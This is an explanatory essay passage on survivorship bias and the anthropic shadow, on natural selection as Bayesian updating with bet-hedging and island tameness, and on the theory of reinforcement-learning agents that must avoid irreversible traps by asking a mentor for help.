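The 5.5 comes from P(frequency | rate), which describes what survivors will find if we already know the true eruption rate. Someone reading the geological record knows the frequency and wants P(rate | frequency). Getting from one to the other with Bayes' rule also requires the probability of each rate among survivors, and survival makes high rates improbable. Thomas calls leaving out this probability a form of base-rate neglect.

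If no eruption is survivable, every survivor will observe an eruption frequency of zero. Thomas says they should be confident that eruptions are rare, just as someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should be confident that heads is rare. Zero is probably an underestimate, because the true chance can't be lower and may be higher, but the same is true of the coin. Someone who started out thinking every possible chance of the event was equally probable would estimate it at 1 in 102 after 100 periods without the event, whether the event was a deadly eruption or a coin landing heads.

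Survivorship bias does affect estimates of the danger on other planets. The average eruption chance is about 30% over all 200,000 planets, but only about 9% over those with survivors. Although the record is a fair guide to an inhabitant's own planet, an inhabitant who assumed that planet was typical would badly underestimate the danger elsewhere.

### Fish, centenarians and a Martian

The shadow seems convincing partly because it resembles cases where a filter does destroy the evidence. Thomas discusses a standard example in which a woman fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about small fish. But suppose she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

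Similarly, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have strong evidence for it.

Humanity may seem to resemble the recruited centenarians, because humans can only ask about the risks they faced if they survived them. Thomas tests this comparison by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens anyone's survival. Both study Earth's record and find the same eruptions, none of which wiped out humanity. Jill would have seen it if Earth had been destroyed, so for her Earth is like a person followed from youth, and she can clearly count its survival as evidence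 of safety.

Jack could not have seen Earth destroyed, but he knows everything about it that Jill knows. The only relevant difference is that each knows which of the two they are. Whatever the eruption rate, their shared evidence leaves two possibilities about who each of them is, and Thomas argues that these are equally probable. Learning which one is true therefore gives neither of them evidence about eruptions, so Jack should reach the same estimate of the eruption rate as Jill. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, similarly argues that this kind of selection is a general problem of inference, not one specific to observers.

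The same argument removes the need for the corrections in the two earlier estimates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that observers would arise, and asked what our long record adds. But the arrival of observers after 200,000 years is part of the evidence for a low risk. When Thomas includes it, the original limits return, even if science always takes 200,000 years. Tegmark and Bostrom also left out evidence, as a precaution, by using only Earth's formation date. Including the fact that vacuum decay has not reached us in 13.7 billion years raises the 95% limit on the average time between catastrophes from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years, which suggests a less dangerous universe than their estimate did.

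### An objection about choices

Even if Jack and Jill should have the same beliefs, it may seem reckless for Jack to act on his. Will Howard raised this worry in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that links to Thomas's paper. He considered a game in which players draw balls from a jar and die if they draw a red one. After many rounds, the survivors must either draw again or accept a fixed 10% risk of death. They have seen only safe draws, so they will all choose to draw again, however dangerous their jar is. Howard argued that players who always make the same choice cannot be using the evidence well.

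Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 1% red balls and 1,000 have jars with 20%. The players know these numbers but not which kind of jar they have. After ten draws, about 904 of the first group and 107 of the second are alive. Another draw would kill about 31 of these survivors, compared with about 101 under the fixed risk, so the survivors are right to draw again. Most of the players with 20% jars, for whom drawing again would be a mistake, are already dead. Howard simulated his own version of the game and withdrew the objection.

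### Which observer one is

The count of planets assumed that some were dangerous and others safer. That is reasonable for volcanoes, which depend on a planet's geology, but not for vacuum decay, which depends on laws of physics that are presumably the same everywhere. If all 200,000 planets shared one eruption chance, about 279 would have survivors at a chance of 1/2, and about 78,200 at a chance of 1/11. Somebody would be alive in either case, and whether their own survival is evidence for the lower chance depends on how people should reason about which observer they are.

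Two assumptions dominate this debate. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, which makes worlds with more observers more probable. Survival then favours the lower chance by 281 to 1, as before. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, or from some subset of them called a reference class. If the reference class contains only people alive after 11 periods, we were certain to find ourselves alive then under either hypothesis. Survival is then no evidence for either, so only the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher chance remains and the anthropic shadow applies in full.

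That result depends on an unusually narrow reference class. In a comment on Rose's post, Trammell considers a world that lasts at most two years, with one observer alive each year. The risk of extinction after the first year is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. If survival were no evidence, someone alive in the second year would still assign a 50% probability to the higher risk.

Under self-sampling, the chance that a random observer is in the second year is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 if the risk is high and 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 if it is low, so the probability that the risk is high is 0.25/0.70, or 36%. Under self-indication, the expected numbers of second-year observers are 0.5 and 0.9, which again gives 36%. Commenters pointed out that Jessica Taylor had already argued that the anthropic shadow fails under both assumptions.

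Lukas Finnveden replied that they agree only because there is one planet. He worked out the case of two planets with the same unknown risk, and his method extends to larger numbers:

| Planets sharing the risk | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 36% |
| Two | 36% | 39% |
| Very many | 36% | 41% |
| Very many, counting only second-year observers | 36% | 50% |

With many planets, self-sampling makes survival weaker evidence against the high risk, but survival still lowers that risk's probability. Trammell attributes this weakening to a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, and knows of nobody who has defended the narrow reference class that would produce a full anthropic shadow. Finnveden notes that Ćirković and colleagues never mention reference classes. Toby Crisford, who argued against the shadow in *Against Anthropic Shadow* before Thomas's paper appeared,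 also found that other inhabited worlds could produce a shadow only with a strange reference class.

### The doomsday argument and the evidence of existing

The doomsday argument shows why people disagree about the two assumptions. Suppose there will ever be either one trillion or two trillion humans, with equal probability, and you learn that you are among the first trillion. Under self-sampling, your chance of being among them was 100% if the total is one trillion and 50% if it is two trillion. The probability that humanity ends at one trillion therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Many people find it hard to believe that they could learn this just from their place in the order of births.

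Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, argues that the doomsday argument assumes you were certain to exist. If there are only one trillion humans, you might never have been born. Suppose your chance of being born is 50% in that case and 100% if there are two trillion. Your chance of being among the first trillion is then 1/2 either way, so learning that you are leaves the probability of each total at 1/2. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) also finds that the argument cancels completely if we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist.

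Hansen's general rule is that we should use all our evidence, including the fact that we exist. Under that rule, humanity's survival clearly counts as evidence of low risk. The drawback is that our existence also becomes strong evidence for any theory with many observers. Hansen accepts that his view shifts belief massively towards the existence of many universes, and critics mock this style of reasoning as "presumptuous".

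Thomas avoids choosing between the two assumptions. He relies on the principle that if we know an event has chance p, we should normally give it probability p before we see the outcome, without first working out how the event would affect the number of people. People reason this way about coins, and he sees no reason to treat eruptions differently. He admits that this step is controversial. Someone who applies the self-sampling assumption before knowing who they are will sometimes have to violate his principle.

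The wider dispute continues. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that its own argument has to settle whether the existence of life is evidence or something to take as given from the start. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) recommends conditioning on everything a reasoner knows, including their memories, while allowing that the reasoner might have had the evidence of a different human or an alien. But the dispute matters little for hazards that vary from planet to planet. The count of 200,000 planets gives the same answer under both assumptions, even with the narrow reference class, because most people who find a quiet history live on quiet planets.

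### How much a short record can show

Some writers still rely on the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that survivorship bias hides how close Earth may be to a sterilising catastrophe, so that a small human disturbance could set off runaway global warming. But if Earth's climate had been that fragile for long, the catastrophe would probably have happened already, so our long history is some evidence against this too. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, akarlin (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that the shadow extends into the future. He reasons that if advanced AI would probably kill everyone, we should expect a war or pandemic that delays it, because most observers live in histories that continue. This needs a much stronger assumption than the original shadow, because it uses people who may exist later to predict what will happen now.

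Even if survival does not hide past risks, a survivor's record may be too short to be reassuring. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws for a few months without an accident and declares it safe. A few lucky months are too little evidence to outweigh the strong reasons we already have to think that chainsaws are dangerous.

Dynomight applies the same reasoning to 62 years without nuclear war and concludes that we should modestly lower our estimate of the risk. If the risk of war were 5% a year, the chance of 62 peaceful years would be about 4%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance would be about 54%, so the record is only weak evidence against it. The shadow would have little effect here, since most nuclear wars would probably leave people alive to record them.

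Humanity's 200,000-year survival record can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction from nuclear war, because it covers only dangers our ancestors also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in human extinction. A 1% yearly risk of war would then mean a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of extinction, more than eight times their upper limit of 1 in 870,000 for all natural causes combined.

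## How a lineage learns from deaths that no individual can learn from

A species can learn from the deaths of some of its members, though not from its own extinction, because those deaths can change what the next generation inherits. Suppose a berry kills 20% of the animals that eat it, before they breed, and 1% of the animals have an inherited distaste for it. In a population of 1,000, 10 animals avoid the berry and 990 eat it, of which 198 die. The 10 avoiders now make up about 1.25% of the 802 survivors, up from 1% of the original population. If the survivors breed equally well and their young inherit their response to the berry, the next generation starts with that share.

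The deaths have changed the lineage, the line of descent whose inherited traits shift as some members die or fail to reproduce. No individual animal has learned that the berry can kill, because the dead cannot learn and the survivors that ate it know it only as food.

### Selection as updating

For any inherited trait, the calculation is

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

A trait's fitness is the average number of offspring that animals with the trait leave. Only survival differs here, so we can set fitness at 1 for avoiders and 0.8 for eaters, which gives a mean fitness of 0.802. Biologists call this formula the replicator equation, and it is the same as the first section's formula for survivors, with "the animal avoids the berry" as the feature X. The filter would mislead an analyst who assumed the survivors were typical, but it adapts the population because only survivors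 breed.

The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, as Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed independently. A trait's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, its fitness to the likelihood, and its new share to the posterior. Each generation multiplies the odds of avoiders to eaters by 1/0.8, or 1.25:

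| Generations | Share that avoids the berry | Deaths from the berry per 1,000 animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 198 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 183 |
| 21 | 52% | 95 |
| 30 | 89% | 22 |
| 40 | 98.7% | 3 |

If the population breeds back to 1,000 each time, about 3,600 animals die of the berry before half the population avoids it.

The traveller who wondered whether she alone was protected on route B also multiplied her odds of being protected by 1.25 after every journey. But if she was unprotected, her growing confidence did not reduce her danger. By contrast, a population with more avoiders does lose fewer animals.

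This works only if animals with some inherited traits die more often than animals with others. If every animal ate the berry, each type's fitness would equal the mean, and 200 in every 1,000 animals would keep dying.

Biologists disagree about how much the match with Bayes' rule explains. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) argues that the analogy so far offers "little more than a match of labels". In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt and colleagues (2025) propose treating fitness as a likelihood. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) points out that many things grow in proportion to their size without inferring anything, and that the match fails once mutation enters. Mutation keeps adding new hypotheses to a set that Bayes' rule would only reweigh.

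The equation also leaves out chance, which matters when few animals carry a trait. Suppose a single mutant avoids the berry in a population of steady size, so that avoiders leave 1.25 offspring on average while they are rare. If the number of offspring per animal follows a Poisson distribution with that average, the mutant's line still dies out about 63% of the time.

Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments. A mutant shares its surroundings and nearly all its genes with its parent, so the difference in their fitness measures the mutation's effect, much as a trial compares treated patients with untreated ones. The analogy fits best for organisms that reproduce asexually in an unchanging environment. It has the advantage of explaining where new traits come from, but selection still determines which of them spread, in proportion to their fitness.

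### Disasters that come too rarely

Selection can spread avoidance of the berry because the berry kills birds in every generation. Now suppose some birds nest on high ground, which protects them from a flood that comes once in 10,000 generations. Food is slightly scarcer there, so the habit lowers fitness by 0.1% per generation. If half the birds have the habit just after one flood, the ratio of birds with it to birds without it is multiplied by 0.999 each generation. By the next flood, the ratio is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so only about one bird in 22,000 nests on high ground.

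A population of 10,000 would probably have no such birds left, so a flood that killed all the others would wipe it out. A population of a million would have about 45 of them.

Over many floods, the habit spreads only if it gains more from each flood than it loses in the generations between. If the habit lowers a bird's reproductive success by a fraction c per generation, and floods come T generations apart, the share of unprotected birds that survive a flood must be less than (1 − c)^T. In this example, the flood would have to kill all but one in 22,000 of them. The table gives the largest c at which a precaution still spreads in the long run, if it protects completely and the population is very large.

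| Unprotected animals killed | Disaster every 100 generations | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69% | 0.069% | 0.0069% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 0.23% | 0.023% |
| 99.9% | 6.7% | 0.69% | 0.069% |

If a disaster becomes ten times rarer, the largest fitness loss worth accepting to prepare for it falls to about a tenth. If the rarer disaster also kills 99.9% instead of 50%, that loss only returns to its original level. Lineages should therefore be well prepared for frequent dangers, even mild ones, and poorly prepared for catastrophes that come once in thousands of generations.

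Fossils show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (Monarrez, Heim and Payne, 2023) covers 6,562 genera (groups of related species) from five classes of sea-floor animals. In ordinary times, a wide geographical range strongly protected genera in every class. In mass extinctions, it protected clams and snails much less, and no protection was detectable in trilobites or either class of brachiopods. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* counts only five major mass extinctions in 550 million years, so traits that would have helped genera survive them have had few chances to spread.

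### Bet-hedging

A lineage can prepare for an unpredictable danger by spreading its risks. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces the idea to Cohen's explanation of why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate when they could. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives until the next year.

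| Share of seeds that germinate | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | × 4 | × 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | × 2.5 | × 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| A third | × 2 | × 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| None | × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 1 |

The geometric mean is the steady yearly growth factor that would give the same long-run result as the actual, varying growth. For two equally likely kinds of year, it is the square root of the product of their growth factors, because each year's seeds produce the next year's and so growth multiplies. Plants whose seeds all germinate have the highest average growth but die out in the first drought. Plants that germinate a third of their seeds grow by about 15% a year over the long run, although their ordinary average is much lower. A gambler who wants to avoid ruin faces the same problem when deciding how much to stake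 on each bet.

*Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* calls the seeds' strategy diversified bet-hedging because the offspring differ. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual has the same all-round design, which is never ideal but never disastrous. *Exclusion rules, bottlenecks and the evolution of bet-hedging* (Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which bet-hedging evolved from scratch in laboratory bacteria.

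Bet-hedging only partly solves the problem of rare disasters, because selection has to establish and maintain it. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (King and Masel, 2007) estimates roughly when a finite population will evolve it. For evolution to favour bet-hedging by a ratio of at least R, the population size multiplied by the rate of the rare event must exceed √R, and the population size multiplied by the advantage of bet-hedging during the event must exceed log R. If the event comes once in 10,000 generations, a ratio of 10 to 1 requires a population of more than about 32,000.

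Competition can also remove a hedge that the population will later need. In *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, Libby and Ratcliff (2019) simulated 1,000 microbes that came in two forms. Each round had a 10% chance of a disaster that killed every microbe of one form. Microbes whose offspring switched form at least 10% of the time rarely died out in 100,000 rounds, while those that switched 2.5% of the time or less always did. But when disasters tended to strike the same form, slow switchers displaced the fast switchers living alongside them, because fast switchers kept producing offspring of the form that disasters kept killing. The population was then almost entirely of the other form, so the first disaster to strike that form could wipe it out, which Libby and Ratcliff call evolutionary suicide.

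*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a calculation in which the type with slightly lower geometric-mean fitness was more likely to take over a small population of about 100 individuals.

### Fears that monkeys learn easily

Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory are generally not afraid of snakes, so they do not inherit the fear itself. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether the monkeys inherit a readiness to learn it. They filmed monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a large toy snake, then edited the film so that the same behaviour seemed to be a reaction to either a toy snake or artificial flowers.

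Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version or the other over 12 sessions. Afterwards, each had to reach over a toy snake or flowers to get food. Monkeys that had watched the snake version hesitated and showed signs of fear, while those that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers as quickly as over wooden blocks. A second experiment with 20 monkeys gave the same result with a toy crocodile in place of the snake and a toy rabbit in place of the flowers. In earlier work, monkeys had learned almost equally well whether flowers or toy snakes signalled a reward, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

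The experiments establish that monkeys learn one fear more easily than the other. A natural explanation is that snakes killed many of their ancestors, but the experiments do not test this. For people the evidence is less settled, and *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes* warns against relying too much on laboratory tasks. If the explanation is right, it suggests how a lineage can keep a precaution with little disadvantage. A readiness to learn the fear probably does a monkey very little harm in places without snakes, whereas a monkey born afraid might waste time fleeing from sticks.

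### Wariness lost on islands

When a danger disappears, selection can remove the defence against it. In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, to an island without predators to save them from poisonous cane toads. *The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) compared how island and mainland quolls responded to the scents of dingoes and feral cats. Mainland quolls and their captive-born offspring avoided the scents, which suggests that the response is inherited. The island quolls showed no aversion after only 13 generations.

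That is a very fast decline. For selection alone to reduce a trait from 99% of a population to 1% in 13 generations, animals with the trait must leave about half as many offspring as the rest in every generation. Either wary animals on the island left that many fewer offspring, or something besides selection contributed, such as which animals happened to found the population.

Tameness is common among island animals. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) compared how close a person could walk to lizards of 66 species before the lizards fled. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland. *How to behave when marooned* lists many studies of island animals, but some of those studies don't establish whether the animals inherited their tameness or learned it.

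The loss matters when predators return. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* gives an estimate that 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, largely because of this vulnerability. (The exception in its title is a population of island rattlesnakes that are more defensive than usual.)

Some defences last much longer. California ground squirrels in places without rattlesnakes can still recognise them, after more than 70,000 years according to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* and more than 300,000 according to *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes*. At one generation a year, even the shorter time is long enough for a reduction in fitness of one part in 15,000 per generation to shrink the share of squirrels with this ability from 99% to half. The ability may therefore have almost no effect on fitness, or some other predator may still make the same defences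 useful.

### Learning about death without dying

Pain lets an individual learn about a danger without dying from it. Suppose a careless encounter with fire burns an animal 30% of the time and kills it 1% of the time. An animal that never learned would have a 63% chance of dying within 100 encounters. One that avoids fire after its first burn has only about a 3% chance of ever dying this way, because the burn comes first about 30 times in 31. It may become too wary, as in the hot stove effect, but here excess caution does little harm. Pain doesn't help with dangers that kill without hurting first. People can die of carbon monoxide, which has no smell, with little more warning than a headache.

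Animals can also learn from what happens to others. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an experiment in which five of six young monkeys became afraid of snakes after watching their parents' reactions. *What can other animals tell us about human social cognition* describes another in which young crows watched people in distinctive masks capture adult crows, and so had a chance to learn whom to fear. Like the gatekeeper, these observers can see the outcomes of journeys they did not make.

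Watching others can also falsely reassure an observer. According to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, monkeys that had first watched a calm companion with a snake later learned little or no fear from watching a frightened monkey. That is sensible if the snake was harmless, but if the calm companion was lucky or had already learned to keep its distance, the observer has learned from a survivor that snakes are safer than they are.

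People can learn from deaths they never saw, because others can describe them. They can also reason about deaths that have not happened. Someone planning to cross a river can imagine wading in, work out that the current would sweep them away, and look for a bridge. The philosopher Karl Popper remarked that we can let our theories die in our stead, as this person does by rejecting the plan to wade. Engineers use simulations to do much the same for machines. The person must already know enough about rivers to predict the danger, and must have learned it from something other than a fatal attempt of their own.

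### Why surviving groups seem to start fast

Whole groups of species also die out, and studying only the living ones distorts our picture of the history of life. *History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) examines an effect called the "push of the past", in which groups that survive for a long time tend to have diversified unusually fast at the start, even if nothing about them was special.

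In the model, each species splits in two at a constant rate λ and goes extinct at a constant rate μ. The main example uses λ = 0.5107 and μ = 0.5 per million years, so the number of species grows on average by about 1.1% per million years. A clade is a species and all its descendants. Half of all clades die out within about 2 million years, and only 2.1% last 500 million years.

A founding species has an average of about 210 descendant species after 500 million years, counting the clades that went extinct. Only 2.1% of clades survive that long, so the surviving clades average 210/0.021, or about 10,000 species. Steady growth at 0.0107 per million years would have produced only about 210, and much of the extra growth came at the beginning.

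A clade is most vulnerable when it has only one species. Let s be the chance that one species has descendants alive today. If it splits almost immediately, the clade has two chances, and at least one line survives with probability 2s − s². Dividing by s, as in the formula for survivors, shows that early splits are 2 − s times as common in surviving clades as in clades generally. Surviving clades therefore begin by diversifying at a rate of

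R₀ = (2 − s) × λ

Extinction doesn't reduce this initial rate, because losing the only species would have ended the clade. In the example, R₀ is about 1.01, nearly 100 times the long-run rate of 0.0107. The clade then seems to slow down, although the chances of splitting and extinction never changed. In individual clades, the observed rate over the first million years could be anywhere from 0 to about 3.

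The push grows with the extinction rate. If nothing ever went extinct, s would be 1 and R₀ would equal λ, leaving no push at all. For birds, Budd and Mann assume an extinction rate of 0.5 and about 70 million years to produce 10,000 species. They estimate an initial rate of about 1.21, falling over 5 to 10 million years towards 0.107. (They describe the initial rate as about 20 times the background rate, but these figures make it about 11 times.)

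The same thing happens after a mass extinction. Suppose a disaster 250 million years ago left one species of a clade that would otherwise have 1,000 living species. At the average growth rate, we would expect three species today. If we know that the clade survived, the model gives about 240. Palaeontologists often explain bursts of new species after mass extinctions by the habitats that extinct species left empty. That may be right, but a burst in a surviving clade is weak evidence for it, because surviving clades would show one even without empty habitats.

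Budd and Mann suggest looking for bursts of diversification in clades that soon died out, or across a whole clade that was already well established, because the push of the past is a much weaker explanation for those bursts. Extinct groups can also show when the constant-rate model is wrong. Trilobites diversified rapidly, then slowly declined to extinction. A constant positive growth rate cannot realistically reproduce this pattern, although repeated mass extinctions might have left few enough trilobites for them to die out by chance.

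Choosing to study large clades adds another bias. If a clade has ten times as many living species as the model predicts for survivors, the lines leading to those species multiplied about ten times as fast as usual at the start. People who study the most successful groups, such as the arthropods, will therefore find especially fast early diversification.

Budd and Mann argue that this could also mislead molecular clocks, which use genetic differences between living species to estimate when their ancestors separated. If genetic change was faster near the start of a large clade, a clock that assumes a slower rate will make the clade look too old. This could help explain why molecular clocks date the first animals well before the oldest animal fossils. *Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups* disputes this, arguing that the older dates are compatible with the way clades diversify.

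## How artificial agents can learn about dangers they could not survive

A lineage can adapt to a danger that kills some of its members. Engineers can give a machine the same advantage by letting it die in a simulation and restarting it with what it learned.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. It tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring the most reward over time.

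When an agent dies in a simulator, the engineer resets the simulator and the agent starts again, keeping what it has learned. An agent that takes a simulated route B 1,000 times will die about 200 times and will estimate the danger correctly to within a few percentage points. With resets, the agent remembers every bad outcome on route B, as learners do on route A. But the estimate is only as good as the simulator, and a simulator built from driving records with few crashes may get the crashes wrong.

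Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Theorists call such an environment ergodic. The assumption lets them judge an agent by its average regret, which is how much less reward it earns per step than a good policy would have. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has low average regret if it can recover from each one, but the measure is useless if the first mistake is fatal.

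*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can find out only by choosing, and it cannot undo the choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result unless it has resets, prior knowledge or help.

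### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores such a world to find the best policy ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

The theorem concerns agents that are guaranteed to become "asymptotically optimal". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its average expected future reward, with less weight on the distant future. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

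The word "every" makes this standard demanding, but the standard does not penalize past mistakes, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, since no policy does better there.

Suppose an agent keeps passing a red button that it has pressed three times and will never press again. A second environment could match the true one exactly, except that a fourth press brings maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experiences in both environments, so it would never press the button a fourth time in the second one either, and would permanently fall short of the best possible value, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies after three million presses, and to any plan with a fixed number of steps. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often in every recognisable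 situation that keeps coming up.

If each press has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will, as with any constant hazard.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it eventually stops having recurring, recognisable chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent with much power to act in the real world can normally destroy itself. They also prove almost the same result for a weaker standard, which requires only the average gap to go to zero.

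The proof needs one assumption, called "No Heaven", that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. An agent that already had such reward could ignore the button and lose nothing. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents they know of try everything even without this assumption.

The theorem sets no time by which the agent will be destroyed, so an agent that presses the button more and more rarely might last a very long time. The theorem also doesn't imply that all exploration is fatal. The agent is eventually destroyed because its guarantee covers even bizarre environments where the millionth press brings paradise. An agent that may dismiss those environments can stop pressing.

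AIXI, which never jumped off the cliff in the earlier example, has this freedom. It is not asymptotically optimal, because it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this time never comes.

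At the start, the agent assigns a 25% chance to the second action already giving a reward of 1, so trying it is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give one drops to 1 in 103. Another try would then have an expected value of at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries it again. The agent will occasionally miss a better action this way, as in the hot stove effect, but in an environment with traps it needs to be able to give up on an action.

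### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor and watching. Most of the time, it takes the action that seems best given its current beliefs. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has a limited amount to learn, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In the long run, it provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it may earn more. The proof does not show that Mentee is safe overall, because it could still walk into a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

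An experiment tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than all three and better than its mentor, while deferring to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

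### Multiplying the chances of survival

Mentee's guarantee concerns reward in the distant future, and an agent also has to survive until then. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival the whole objective. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Let μ_t be 1 minus the hazard at step t, which is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe there. The probability of getting through T steps is then

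μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Regret is the value of this product for the mentor minus its value for the agent. Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent has a 0.1% chance of causing one at each step. The agent is only 0.001 worse than the mentor per step on average, but over 1,000 steps it has a 63% chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as the number of steps grows, whereas most of the theory requires this only of average regret.

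The agent never observes μ_t, because in reality we find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Everything the agent learns about danger must therefore come from the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which lets the agent use the mentor's answers in situations similar to those where it asked. Taking an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. The loss of safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

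Even with this assumption, they prove that an algorithm cannot be safe in general if it asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero. Its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

Their proof uses an environment where a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation. The range is split into equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other. The wrong action is slightly dangerous, and the danger is greatest in the middle of the section.

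Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it can only guess. It will choose wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The agent could have stayed safe by asking one question in each section, about 10,000 in total. But in the theorem, the environment is chosen to defeat an algorithm that is already fixed. More sections mean more places to ask about, though each mistake also becomes less dangerous. With a million sections, even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. If the share of steps spent asking shrinks to zero, there is always an intermediate number of sections that is too large for the agent to cover but small enough that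 its mistakes are dangerous in total.

### Mentors whose rules can be learned

This environment is hard because the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, with a separate answer for every section. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable by the field's usual standards. For example, a mentor might cross a pass whenever the wind is below some fixed speed. The agent doesn't know the speed, but each answer narrows it down.

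For such classes, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero. It keeps a set of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that have disagreed with the mentor. It also asks for help in two circumstances:

- at random, with a small probability, to keep testing the candidates
- whenever the situation is far from every situation where the mentor is known to have chosen the action it now proposes

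The random questions limit how often the agent differs from the mentor. Asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each difference can be. (The result also needs some technical conditions. In the wind example, an adversary must not be able to choose each day's wind speed too precisely.)

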